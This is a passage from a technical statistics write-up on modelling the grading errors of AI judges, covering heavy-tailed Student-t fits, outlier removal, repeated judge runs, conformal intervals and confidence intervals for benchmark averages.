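The mixture has a kurtosis of κ = 29.7, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so we need about 1,400 errors to estimate its variance as precisely as we could estimate a Gaussian's from 100. With only 20 errors from the mixture, the standard error of the variance estimate is larger than the variance itself.

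The kurtosis of a Student-t is 3 + 6/(ν − 4) for ν above 4, and infinite for ν of 4 or less. *A tail-regression estimator for heavy-tailed distributions of known tail indices* (2019) explains that when the kurtosis is infinite, the sample variance has infinite variance. The sample variance still approaches the true variance when ν is above 2, but slowly. At ν = 3, its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving that error takes about eight times as much data. The Gaussian range at ν = 3 was slightly too wide when the analyst knew the variance, but an estimate from a calibration sample of ordinary size may be far from the true variance. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, warns that samples from heavy-tailed distributions are therefore likely to understate the variance.

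*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes a proof that there is a limit on how accurately any method can estimate a mean. The proof uses two distributions that are zero except for one rare, large value, which is positive in one and negative in the other. If that value has probability p, a sample of n misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Such a sample contains only zeros under both distributions, so no method can tell which one it came from.

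*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) gives a similar result for the variance. It studies distributions with a "variance gap", where most of the variance comes from rare observations. In its example, the rare group makes up about 1.5% of the population, or an average of three observations in a sample of 200. About 5% of such samples contain none of them and look like data from a narrow Gaussian. The paper shows that a sample can give a lower limit for the variance, but that an upper limit requires an assumption about how much of the variance comes from rare observations.

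One such assumption is that no error can be larger than the grading scale. The size of the calibration sample also limits what the analyst can conclude about unseen errors. If 20 randomly chosen answers include no large error, the analyst can be 95% confident only that large errors occur on at most 14% of answers. A sample needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 5% of all answers.

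### When the variance is infinite

A Student-t distribution with ν of 2 or less has no finite variance. An analyst can still calculate the sample variance, but it doesn't converge as the sample grows, because occasionally a single error outweighs all the earlier ones combined and makes the sample variance jump.

When the error variance is infinite, the Gaussian range eventually becomes too wide as the number of errors grows. At ν = 1, the true 95% range is ±12.7 times the scale. The median Gaussian range is about ±23 times the scale with 100 errors and about ±230 times with 10,000. With ten errors, it is usually too narrow. The width of the Gaussian range therefore depends on the sample size, and infinite variance alone does not show that the range is too narrow.

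On a bounded grading scale, the sample variance converges as the sample grows, even if the best-fitting ν is 2 or less. The value it converges to depends on where the scale cuts off the tail.

### Removing outliers first

Some analysts delete the largest errors as atypical before calculating the variance, which narrows the range whatever the distribution. If errors are exactly Gaussian and the analyst removes the most extreme 5%, the standard deviation falls by 13%, and the resulting "95%" range contains only 91% of all errors.

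Deleting outliers can also turn a range that is too wide into one that is too narrow. In the example where 5% of answers have the wider errors, suppose the analyst has plenty of data but discards every error larger than 15 points in either direction. This removes only 2.3% of the errors, but the standard deviation falls from 5.3 to 3.3 points and the 95% range shrinks from ±10.5 to ±6.4 points. The share of all errors, including the deleted ones, that fall inside the 95% range drops from 97% to 93%. The 99% range becomes ±8.4 points and contains 96% of all errors.

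Hammouda and colleagues point out that rare observations belong to the population under study, so removing them changes the quantity being estimated. Taleb makes a similar objection but allows an exception for false outliers, such as clerical errors. In grading, a reference grade typed as 10 instead of 100 is a clerical error, and the analyst should correct it. But if software transcribes a student's handwriting badly and will also transcribe the answers on the full benchmark, it will cause large errors there too, so those errors belong in the variance.

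### Repeated runs of one judge

A language-model judge can give different grades when it grades the same answer twice, because it generates text partly at random. Running the judge several times is cheap and needs no expert, so the spread of the repeated grades is a tempting measure of grading error. But it leaves out every mistake that the judge makes each time. If a judge's error on an answer has a part that stays the same in every run and an independent part that changes, then

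variance of the errors = variance of the constant part + variance between runs.

Repeated runs measure only the last term.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The variance between runs was 1,877, which gives a standard deviation of 43 points and a Gaussian 95% range of ±85. After subtracting each judge's average error, the remaining errors against human scores had standard deviations of 153 to 180 points. These give 95% ranges of about ±300 to ±353, roughly four times as wide as the range based on variance between runs.

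Subtracting the average errors also hides large differences between the judges' averages, which ranged from 189 points below the human scores to 30 above. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, because each essay had only one, from an online essay-marking service. Even so, repeated runs could not have shown how far the judges were from the human scores.

The variance between runs also depends on temperature, a setting chosen by the analyst that controls how much randomness a model uses when it generates text. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7, which accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. One judge gave identical scores every time at a temperature of zero, so an error range computed from its repeated runs would have zero width. Average severity hardly changed with temperature for any of the judges.

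The gap was even larger for two small, older judges. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 short answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. Yet their scores differed from the nine human graders' mean score by an average of 27.7 and 18.6 points, respectively. The human graders agreed closely with one another, so errors in the human mean explain little of this difference.

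*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) also reports very high agreement between repeated runs for three GPT models and a Gemini model. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.886 and 0.969. Combining several runs did not meaningfully improve accuracy, because the judges tended to repeat their mistakes.

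Published intervals do not always include these repeated mistakes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, ran GPT-4o Mini as a judge ten times on 200 answers per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. *MÖVE* correctly presents them as a test of the judge's stability, but a reader who took them for the full uncertainty of the grades would be too confident. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, had GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 52 submissions four times each to test consistency, and treated agreement with experts separately.

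### When the common claim holds

The claim that a Gaussian 95% range for single grader errors is too narrow is true when:

- the calibration sample contains too few of the rare large errors, or none;
- large errors are common enough that the true 95% limit lies among them, as in the example where a fifth of answers have the wider errors;
- the analyst has removed genuine large errors before calculating the variance;
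- the spread comes from repeated runs of one judge, and the judge makes substantial errors that stay the same from run to run.

The claim is false, or makes no practical difference, when the analyst has ample data and:

- the errors follow a Student-t with ν between 2 and just under 4, for which the Gaussian range is too wide;
- the errors follow a Student-t with a larger ν, for which the range is at most 2% too narrow;
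- large errors are rare, as in the examples where 1% or 5% of answers have the wider errors, for which the range is too wide.

The data leave the claim undecided when:

- a small calibration sample contains no large errors, because the judge may never make them or the sample may have missed them;
- a small sample contains one or two large errors, because these may overstate or understate how common such errors are;
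- the best-fitting ν is 2 or less, because the width of the Gaussian range then depends on the sample size and on the ends of the grading scale.

A Gaussian fit gives too narrow a range much more often at 99% than at 95%. With ample data, its 99% range was too narrow for every Student-t distribution in the table and for the example where 5% of answers have the wider errors.

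## Fitting a Student-t distribution to grader errors

A single large error can dominate a Gaussian fit. It has much less influence on the scale of a Student-t fit, whose heavier tails partly account for such errors. The Student-t range can therefore be wider or narrower than the Gaussian one, depending largely on whether the calibration sample includes a large error.

### The likelihood and the weights

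The usual way to fit the distribution is maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed errors under a given choice of parameters, and the analyst looks for the parameters that make it as high as possible. For n independent errors e₁ to eₙ, its logarithm is

log L = n × [ln Γ((ν+1)/2) − ln Γ(ν/2) − ½ ln(πν) − ln σ] − ((ν+1)/2) × Σ ln(1 + zᵢ²),

where zᵢ² here stands for (eᵢ − μ)²/(νσ²). Setting the derivatives for μ and σ to zero gives two weighted averages:

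μ = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ and σ² = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − μ)²,

with weights

wᵢ = (ν + 1) / (ν + squared standardised error),

where the standardised error is (eᵢ − μ)/σ. The weights depend on μ and σ, and μ and σ depend on the weights, so the analyst starts with a guess and alternates between the two until the numbers stop changing. Ng and colleagues trace this approach to a 1989 paper by Lange, Little and Taylor, which used a procedure of this kind, the expectation-maximisation algorithm, for a wide range of models with Student-t errors.

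An error one scale from the centre has a weight of 1 for any ν. At ν = 3, an error at the centre has a weight of 1.33, and one ten scales away has a weight of 0.04. As ν grows, all the weights approach 1 and the fit becomes Gaussian.

In the earlier mixture of Gaussians, where the variance V differs from answer to answer, the weight is the expected value of σ²/V given the error on that answer. A large error suggests that the answer was hard to grade, so that answer contributes little to the estimate for the rest.

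### Ten errors, with and without the largest

Suppose a judge grades on a scale from 0 to 100, and a calibration sample of ten answers gives the errors −5, −3, −2, −1, −1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 20. We fix the centre at 0 and ν at 3 to keep the arithmetic short.

The squared errors add up to 465, of which the last error contributes 400. With the centre fixed, the Gaussian standard deviation is √(465/10) = 6.8 points, and the 95% range is ±13.4.

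For the Student-t, we can start with a scale of 6.8. The error of 20 then has a weight of 0.34, and the weighted average of the squared errors gives a new scale of 4.6. Repeating these steps gives 3.8, 3.4 and 3.2, and the scale settles at 3.04. By then the error of 20 has a weight of 0.09, so it adds 35 to the weighted sum of squares instead of 400. The 95% range is 3.18 times the scale, or ±9.7 points, which is narrower than the Gaussian range.

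If the sample had not included the error of 20, the Gaussian standard deviation would be 2.7 and the Student-t scale 2.3, and the Student-t range would be wider than the Gaussian range. The last row of the table shows the results when the largest error is 80 instead of 20.

| Errors in the sample | Gaussian 95% range | Student-t 95% range, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | ±13.4 | ±9.7 |
| Without the 20 | ±5.3 | ±7.3 |
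| With 80 in place of 20 | ±49.8 | ±10.0 |

The Student-t range is much more stable, but it may still be wrong. If the judge makes a 20-point error on one answer in ten, a symmetric 95% range has to reach 20 points, and both ranges from the full sample are too narrow. If such errors occur once in a thousand grades, both are probably too wide. A sample of ten errors is too small to determine which is the case.

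The result also depends on how the analyst sets the scale. In *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that predict a quantity and its uncertainty. They fixed ν at 5 and chose the scale so that the Student-t had the same variance as the network's sampled predictions. As the previous section showed, matching the variance at ν = 3 or above gives a 95% range close to the Gaussian one. For the ten errors above, with ν = 3, matching the variance gives ±12.5 points, so the Student-t range can be ±9.7 or ±12.5 points for the same data and the same ν.

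### Why small samples barely determine ν

To estimate ν, the analyst can find the best scale for each value of ν and compare the resulting likelihoods. For the ten errors, with the centre still at 0, this gives:

| ν | Best scale | 95% range | Likelihood relative to ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | ±28.9 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.7 | ±11.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | ±9.7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3.6 | ±9.3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4.8 | ±10.6 | 0.12 |
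| Gaussian | 6.8 | ±13.4 | 0.04 |

The likelihood is highest just below ν = 2 but is nearly flat around that value. A standard large-sample rule, which includes every value with at least 15% of the maximum likelihood, gives a range for ν of about 0.6 to 8.5. The 95% range changes little for ν between 3 and 10 but grows quickly as ν falls below 2.

Without the error of 20, the other nine errors have a kurtosis of 2.2, measured around zero. When the kurtosis is below 3, the likelihood rises as ν increases towards infinity, so there may be no finite best value. Ng and colleagues use an equivalent condition, from a 2008 paper by Fonseca and colleagues, to identify samples likely to cause this problem. The Gaussian fits these nine errors better than the Student-t with ν = 3, so an analyst who estimated ν from them would get the Gaussian range of ±5.3. The extra width in the second row of the earlier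 table came entirely from fixing ν at 3.

Larger samples help, but slowly. The Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and the formula that Ng and colleagues give for it implies these approximate standard errors for ν when the scale is also unknown:

| True ν | 50 errors | 200 errors | 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

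These are large-sample approximations, so the entries for 50 errors are rough. In simulations by Ng and colleagues with a true ν of 2 and 300 observations, the typical error in ν was about 0.35, slightly above the formula's 0.29. They used 2,500 observations for ν = 5 and 4,500 for ν = 10, partly because the likelihood could be flat or numerically unstable in smaller samples. Adjusting for the other estimated parameters reduced the error in ν when the model had 40 or more regression coefficients. It made no useful difference with one or two, so plain maximum likelihood is adequate for a simple fit to grader errors.

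### Priors and earlier data

Lange, Little and Taylor advised estimating ν in large samples and fixing it in small ones. A Bayesian analysis is a compromise between the two. Before looking at the errors, the analyst describes the plausible values of ν with a probability distribution called the prior. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to get the posterior, which describes the plausible values of ν given the errors.

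Gelman (2015), in *Do we have any recommendations for priors for student_t's degrees of freedom*, passes on a colleague's advice to use a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.1 as an easy default prior for the degrees of freedom, ν. This prior, which Juárez and Steel proposed in 2010, has a mean of 20 and puts 95% of its probability between 2.4 and 55.7. PyMC3's *Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the T-Test*, a software tutorial based on a 2013 paper by Kruschke, sets ν to 1 plus a draw from an exponential distribution with mean 29. That prior covers both heavy-tailed and nearly Gaussian data.

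Both priors give little probability to very heavy tails. The gamma prior puts 6% of its probability below ν = 4, and Kruschke's puts 10% there. Both therefore pull the fit towards the Gaussian when the calibration sample is small. For the ten errors above, the likelihood is about eight times as high at ν = 2 as at ν = 10, but the gamma prior's density is 2.2 times as high at ν = 10 as at ν = 2.

A commenter on Gelman's post preferred a gamma prior with shape 1, which puts 33% of its probability below ν = 4, and argued that the prior should allow ν below 1. Gelman questioned why anyone would need values that low. Another commenter recommended "penalised complexity" priors, which start from the Gaussian and give larger departures from it progressively less probability.

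Vallejos and Steel (2013), in *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors*, report that there is no consensus on a prior for ν. They prove that the Jeffreys rule, a standard automatic way to choose a prior, fails in this model because the posterior has infinite total probability. Earlier studies had used the Jeffreys prior and found that their 95% intervals for ν had very poor coverage with 30 observations. Vallejos and Steel recommend a variant that treats the regression coefficients separately, which does give a valid posterior.

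Earlier grades from the same judge are more informative about ν than a default prior. If a previous benchmark provided several hundred paired grades, the analyst can base the prior for the new sample on the posterior for ν from those grades. The prior should be somewhat wider than that posterior because the shape of a judge's errors may change between benchmarks, just as the ranking of Grayzel's three proof judges changed between two sets of proofs.

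### Uncertainty about the fitted parameters

The range of ±9.7 points treats the fitted scale as exact. If ν is known, the standard error of ln σ is approximately

√((ν + 3)/(2νn)),

which is 0.32 for ν = 3 and ten errors. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the scale therefore runs from 1.6 to 5.7 points, and the corresponding error ranges run from ±5.2 to ±18.

To include this uncertainty in a single range, the analyst can draw a scale (and a ν, if it is unknown) from the posterior, draw one error from the Student-t with those parameters, and repeat both steps many thousands of times. The range then runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated errors. For the ten errors, with ν still fixed at 3 and a prior that is flat in ln σ, it widens from ±9.7 to ±11.4. Gosset's equivalent correction widens the Gaussian range from ±13.4 to ±15.2.

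The analyst could instead use the bootstrap, drawing many new samples of ten from the observed errors, with replacement, and refitting the model to each. About 35% of these samples would leave out the error of 20, so the bootstrap shows how much the fit depends on it. But no resample can contain a kind of error that was absent from the original sample.

### When many errors are exactly equal

Grades are usually whole numbers, and good graders often agree exactly. This can break a Student-t fit. Suppose s of the n errors are identical. Put the centre at their common value and let the scale σ shrink towards zero:

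- Each identical error multiplies the likelihood by a term proportional to 1/σ, and each of the others by a term proportional to σ^ν.
- The likelihood is then proportional to σ^(ν(n − s) − s), which grows without limit if ν < s/(n − s).

If 67.6% of a judge's errors are exactly zero, the likelihood has no maximum for any ν below 0.676/0.324, or about 2.1. The fitted scale and the width of the 95% range are then both zero. MIT's lecture notes *Cases where estimation behaves strangely or badly* (2012) work through the same argument for ν = 3, where the likelihood has no maximum if more than three-quarters of the errors are zero.

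In RealMath-Eval, Qwen's grades matched exactly 37.9% of the time, which puts the threshold for ν at only 0.6. The second human expert agreed exactly on 41 of 50 answers, which puts it at 4.6. Since 3 is below 4.6, a Student-t with ν = 3 fitted to the expert's errors would have a 95% range of zero width, even though 18% of the grades differed by a point.

If ν is free, the likelihood can be unbounded even without repeated values, because a single error is enough when ν is below 1/(n − 1). In *Multivariate Student-t Regression Models*, Fernández and Steel (1997) therefore call a search for the global maximum "a vacuous exercise". Software that reports a maximum has found a local peak or excluded very small values of ν.

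Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. Fernandez and Steel (1998), in *On the dangers of modelling through continuous distributions*, show that repeated observations rule out the usual Bayesian analysis if ν can take any positive value. A continuous distribution gives every exact value zero probability, but rounded data contain many repeated values.

Their remedy is to treat each recorded value as an interval. With grades in whole points, an error recorded as 3 stands for anything between 2.5 and 3.5, and its contribution to the likelihood is

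F((3.5 − μ)/σ) − F((2.5 − μ)/σ),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a Student-t with centre 0 and scale 1. This is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and the likelihood stays finite.

The published shares for Qwen are detailed enough to fit this model to all 224 of its grades in RealMath-Eval. With the centre fixed at zero and errors of five points or more grouped together, the best-fitting whole-number ν is 3, with a scale of 1.04 points. The data are also compatible with ν from 2 to 5. The log-likelihood is about 11 higher than for the best rounded Gaussian, which is strong evidence for heavier tails and a sharper peak.

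| Qwen's errors | Observed | Rounded Student-t, ν = 3 | Rounded Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 37.9% | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| Three points or less | 96.0% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Five points or more | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Yet the two 95% ranges are almost the same, at ±3.3 points for the Student-t and ±3.2 for the Gaussian. The 99% ranges differ more, at ±6.1 for the Student-t and ±4.2 for the Gaussian. For this judge, the better-fitting model makes a practical difference only in the far tail. The calculation ignores the direction of the errors. It also ignores that the 224 answers come from only 14 problems, which makes the evidence weaker than 224 unrelated answers would provide.

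A simpler remedy is to set a minimum for the scale. Rounding to whole points gives even a perfect grader a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so the minimum should be at least that large. But for a grader as accurate as the second expert, the minimum alone would determine the range. At ν = 3, a minimum of 0.3 gives ±1.0 and a minimum of 0.5 gives ±1.6.

An ordinal model estimates the probability of each permitted grade, given the reference grade, instead of modelling a continuous error. For Luong and colleagues' automatic grader, which can give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, the model could be a table with a row for each reference grade and a column for each of those four grades. Such a table can represent separate peaks in the errors, lenient grading of bad answers and the limits of the scale. Every row needs enough graded answers, unless the analyst assumes that the probabilities change smoothly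 from row to row.

### Mixtures, skewed distributions and empirical quantiles

An analyst can instead fit a two-part mixture like those in the earlier examples, in which a share p of errors comes from a wide Gaussian and the rest from a narrow one. Because p is the share of unreliable grades, it is easier than ν to interpret, discuss with graders, and compare with the results of a manual check.

Maximum likelihood can also fail for a mixture of two Gaussians because, as the MIT notes explain, centring one Gaussian on a single error and shrinking its standard deviation towards zero makes the likelihood grow without limit. Fixing both centres at zero prevents this only if no error is exactly zero, so for grades it is safer to set a minimum standard deviation or use the interval likelihood. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of p. With one blunder in 20 grades, an exact 95% confidence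 interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

If a judge is lenient, its large errors are mostly upward, and a symmetric range is too long on one side and too short on the other. A skewed Student-t adds a fourth parameter that stretches one side of the distribution and compresses the other. Fernández and Steel developed a regression model with such errors that estimates both the skewness and the tails from the data. This model needs more large errors than the symmetric version because they have to determine both parameters.

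A Student-t also works poorly when many large errors are the same size. Ng and colleagues replaced some observations in simulated data with +5 and −5. With 300 observations and 80 coefficients, Student-t regression with an estimated ν still beat ordinary least squares when 20% of the observations were replaced. At 30%, the two methods did about equally well. These results concern regression coefficients, not error ranges, but they suggest caution for judges whose scale leaves out the middle grades.

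Empirical quantiles avoid these assumptions about shape. The analyst sorts the errors and takes the limits from the data. The analyst needs at least 39 errors for an average of at most 2.5% of new errors to fall beyond each limit. With exactly 39, the limits are the smallest and largest errors, which vary a great deal from one sample to the next.

### Conformal intervals for judge scores

Conformal prediction turns empirical quantiles into a range with a guaranteed average coverage. In its simplest form, the analyst takes the absolute errors |eᵢ| from a calibration sample of n answers and sorts them from smallest to largest. For coverage of 1 − α, the half-width q is the error in position

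k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The range for a new answer is the judge's grade plus or minus q.

The guarantee assumes only that the new answer and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the k-th calibration error with probability at least k/(n + 1). With fewer than 19 calibration errors, 95% coverage requires a k larger than n, so the range has to include the whole grading scale. For the ten errors above, a range of ±20 points guarantees only 91% coverage.

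The coverage is an average over possible calibration samples and new answers. With 100 calibration errors, the true coverage of a particular 95% range typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. Coverage can also be much lower for difficult answers than for easy ones.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine more elaborate versions with three language-model judges. Most of these use the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible grade, so the range can be wider for answers the judge was unsure about. They used 30 random splits of each data set, with half for calibration and half for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage. The table shows four of the methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Grades run from 1 to 5, so a range can be at most 4 points wide.

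| Method | Coherence of summaries: coverage | Width | Mathematical reasoning: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 93.2% | 2.87 | 95.7% | 3.53 |
| LVD | 89.8% | 2.73 | 89.6% | 3.08 |
| R2CCP | 89.6% | 2.62 | 85.1% | 2.15 |
| CHR | 83.0% | 2.41 | 78.7% | 1.98 |

The summaries came from a set of 1,600, but the reasoning tasks had only about 200 answers each. Sheng and colleagues suggest that small calibration samples caused the low coverage on reasoning, and found that coverage rose towards 90% as the samples grew. But sample size cannot be the full explanation, because the conformal guarantee holds for samples of any size. Coverage averaged 78.7% over 30 random splits, which suggests that some implementations did not meet the theorem's conditions, for instance by fitting and calibrating on the same answers.

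Rounding the ends of each range to permitted grades raised coverage. A range from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the grade 3, but a range from 2 to 4 contains three grades. For one judge on one reasoning task, such adjustments raised LVD's coverage from 86.0% to 95.5%. The midpoint of the range also estimated the human grade better than the judge's own score did. For the fluency of summaries, using R2CCP's midpoint cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.9 to 0.4, mainly because calibration corrects a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

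Using a single half-width for all answers can work almost as well as more elaborate methods. In Kumar and colleagues' study of answers about images, it gave 89.5% coverage and an average width of 3.23 points, while R2CCP, the best method, gave 90.0% and 3.05 points. Both ranges have the right coverage but are of little practical use, because they span more than three-quarters of the scale. On a set of image captions, each rated by several people, the same judge and method gave ranges 4.5 times narrower. Kumar and colleagues also calibrated easy, medium and hard tasks separately, which narrowed the ranges for easy tasks and improved the coverage for hard ones.

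*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) extends the method to several judges. Liu uses 40% of the data to compute a conformal range for each judge, then combines the ranges by taking a weighted average of their ends. The combined range has no coverage guarantee, so Liu uses another 10% of the data to measure how far the human grades fall outside it, and widens or narrows it to restore the guarantee. On the reasoning tasks, that last step uses only about 20 answers. This is just enough for a 95% range, whose ends would depend on the one answer that the combined range fits worst.

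With several hundred calibration answers from the same benchmark, a conformal range is more suitable than a Student-t range because it needs fewer assumptions. With only 10 or 20, the conformal range is either very wide or unavailable, and any narrower range relies on an assumption about the tail, such as a fixed ν.

### Checking an error model on held-out grades

No published study appears to have fitted a Student-t distribution to the errors of AI judges and tested its coverage on new grades. The conformal studies come closest, but they do not include a Student-t model. Hsia and colleagues found that a Student-t generally predicted better than a Gaussian, whatever the shape of the noise, but they used artificial examples and data on power-plant output and electricity demand. An analyst who wants to use a Student-t for a judge's errors therefore needs to test how well it fits them.

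The test requires paired grades that were not used in the fit. All answers to the same problem should go in the same set, fitting or held-out, because a judge may repeat the same mistake on them. The analyst fits each candidate model to the fitting set and counts how many held-out errors fall inside its 95% range. Counting the errors above and below the range separately is useful because a lenient judge can have 5% of its errors above the range and none below. Counts for the 90% and 99% ranges show whether the model's shape is wrong elsewhere.

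Observed coverage is noisy. With 200 independent held-out grades and a true coverage of 95%, it can easily fall anywhere from 92% to 98%. Distinguishing a true coverage of 93% from 95% takes about 1,000 grades. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide a range is, so a range that includes the entire scale always has 100% coverage.

The log score uses more of the information in each grade. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the error that occurred, averaged over the held-out grades, and higher is better. A single large error can produce a very low score if the model is too narrow, while a model that is too wide scores slightly lower on every ordinary error.

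With only ten errors, we can hold out one at a time, fit the models to the other nine and score the one left out. For the ten errors above, with the centre at 0 and ν at 3, this gives:

| | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out errors inside the 95% range | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Log score for the error of 20 | −29.6 | −8.4 |
| Average log score for the other nine | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Average log score for all ten | −5.6 | −3.2 |

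The Gaussian and the Student-t have identical coverage, but the Student-t has the better log score in both parts of the sample. The Gaussian is far too narrow when the error of 20 is held out, and too wide for the other errors when it is in the fitting set. Most of the overall difference in log score comes from one grade, so another sample from the same judge could give a different result.

These scores use probability densities, which is harmless when the fitted scale is several points. When graders are accurate and grades are whole numbers, the score should use the probability of the rounded error instead. Otherwise a model with a tiny scale can score arbitrarily high on exact matches, for the same reason that the likelihood had no maximum.

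The log score assesses the whole distribution, so a model can have a better log score without giving a better 95% range, as the fits to Qwen's errors show. If the analyst needs only the 95% range, coverage and width matter most, and the Gaussian may be good enough. The log score and the number of errors outside the 99% range are more relevant for estimating how often a judge is off by five points or more. If the judge will grade a new benchmark, the held-out grades should come from a different benchmark than the fitting set, because a random split of one benchmark cannot show whether the errors have the same shape on another.

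## From single errors to the confidence interval of an average score

The shape of the error distribution strongly affects the range of single grader errors, but has much less effect on the confidence interval of an average. Analysts need such an interval for the average judged grade on a benchmark and for the average grader error in a calibration sample, which they can use to correct that grade. In both cases the usual 95% interval, which Miller recommends, is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation of the n independent values. Judged grades already include the grader errors, so s reflects those errors without a separate model.

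For pass/fail scores with a share p of passes, s/√n becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used this formula for partial-credit scores, which usually makes the interval too wide. In the first section's example, the average grade is 4.2 out of 7 and the standard deviation is 2. Treating 4.2/7 = 0.6 as a pass rate would make the interval 1.7 times as wide as it should be.

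Miller also splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that changes when the same question is run again. Adding questions reduces both parts, but repeated runs reduce only the second. In that example, the reference grades contribute 2.56 to the variance and the judge's errors contribute 1.44. Even if all of the judge's errors varied randomly from run to run, unlimited regrading would reduce the standard error only from 0.20 to 0.16.

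### Pass/fail scores on small benchmarks

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tests the usual interval on simulated benchmarks, where the true accuracy is known. The simulation draws 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generates 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contain the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contain it even less often.

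Part of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. For these scores, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and, in this simulation, always misses the true value. Every number of passes is equally likely in the simulation, so a perfect or zero score occurs in 2 of 101 cases with 100 questions, 2 of 11 with ten, and half of all cases with three.

Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior on the accuracy, had close to the right coverage at every size. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ for which the observed pass rate is within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. For a model that passes all 20 questions, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, the Wilson interval from 84% to 100%, and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%. Bootstrap intervals did badly too, and the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

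These failures come from small samples and from the skewed distribution of pass/fail scores when the accuracy is near 0 or 1, not from heavy-tailed grader errors. The tests of a single model used only pass/fail scores, so their coverage figures do not apply directly to grades from 0 to 7.

### Why symmetric heavy tails do little harm

Averaging thins out the tails. If n independent errors each have skewness γ and kurtosis κ, their average has skewness γ/√n and kurtosis 3 + (κ − 3)/n. The second invented judge from the first section was exactly right on 96% of answers, six points too high on 2% and six points too low on 2%. Its errors have a kurtosis of 25, but the average of 100 of them has a kurtosis of 3.22, close to the Gaussian value of 3.

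Large errors also widen the interval. Suppose that 99 errors in a sample are zero and one is c. The average and its standard error are then both exactly c/100. However large c is, the average is one standard error from zero, so the interval still contains zero. With k errors of the same size and sign, the average is about √k standard errors from zero. For this judge, whose true average error is zero, the interval from a sample of 100 can exclude zero only if the sample contains at least four large errors and a large majority of them have the same sign.

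Adding up the probabilities for every possible number of large errors gives a coverage of 95.8% for the t interval, which replaces the usual multiplier with Gosset's, 1.98 for 100 observations. The t interval for the judge's average error is therefore slightly wider than it needs to be, even though the judge's single errors are about as far from Gaussian as grader errors get.

Peter Hall derived a general approximation in 1988 for several kinds of interval, and Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, added the t interval. For a 95% interval it gives

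coverage ≈ 95% + [1.6 × (κ − 3) − 24.7 × γ²]/n percentage points.

Kurtosis above 3 therefore raises the coverage, and skewness in either direction lowers it. *A Sheet of Maple to Compute Second-Order Edgeworth Expansions and Related Quantities* (2018) derives such expansions by computer algebra and has the same terms with the same signs. The approximation assumes a smoother distribution than whole-number grades have, but for this judge it gives 95.4%, close to the 95.8% above.

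The sign of the kurtosis term depends on the confidence level. The full formula multiplies κ − 3 by z² − 3, where z is the Gaussian multiplier (1.96 for 95%). The second factor is positive only if z is above √3, or 1.73, a confidence level of about 92%. Heavy tails therefore raise the coverage of 95% and 99% intervals but can lower that of 90% intervals. Benjamini (1983) proved in *Is the t test really conservative when the parent distribution is long-tailed?* that the t test is conservative for long-tailed symmetric distributions only when the critical value is large enough, and gave examples of the opposite at lower values.

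*Student's t-test for scale mixture errors* (Székely, 2006) proves a stronger result that also holds for small samples. It covers errors that are Gaussian around a common centre but whose variance may differ between observations, including Student-t errors and the earlier mixtures of easy and hard answers. For all such errors, the 95% t interval contains the centre at least 95% of the time. At 90%, the worst case in large samples requires a multiplier of 1.650 instead of 1.645, a negligible difference.

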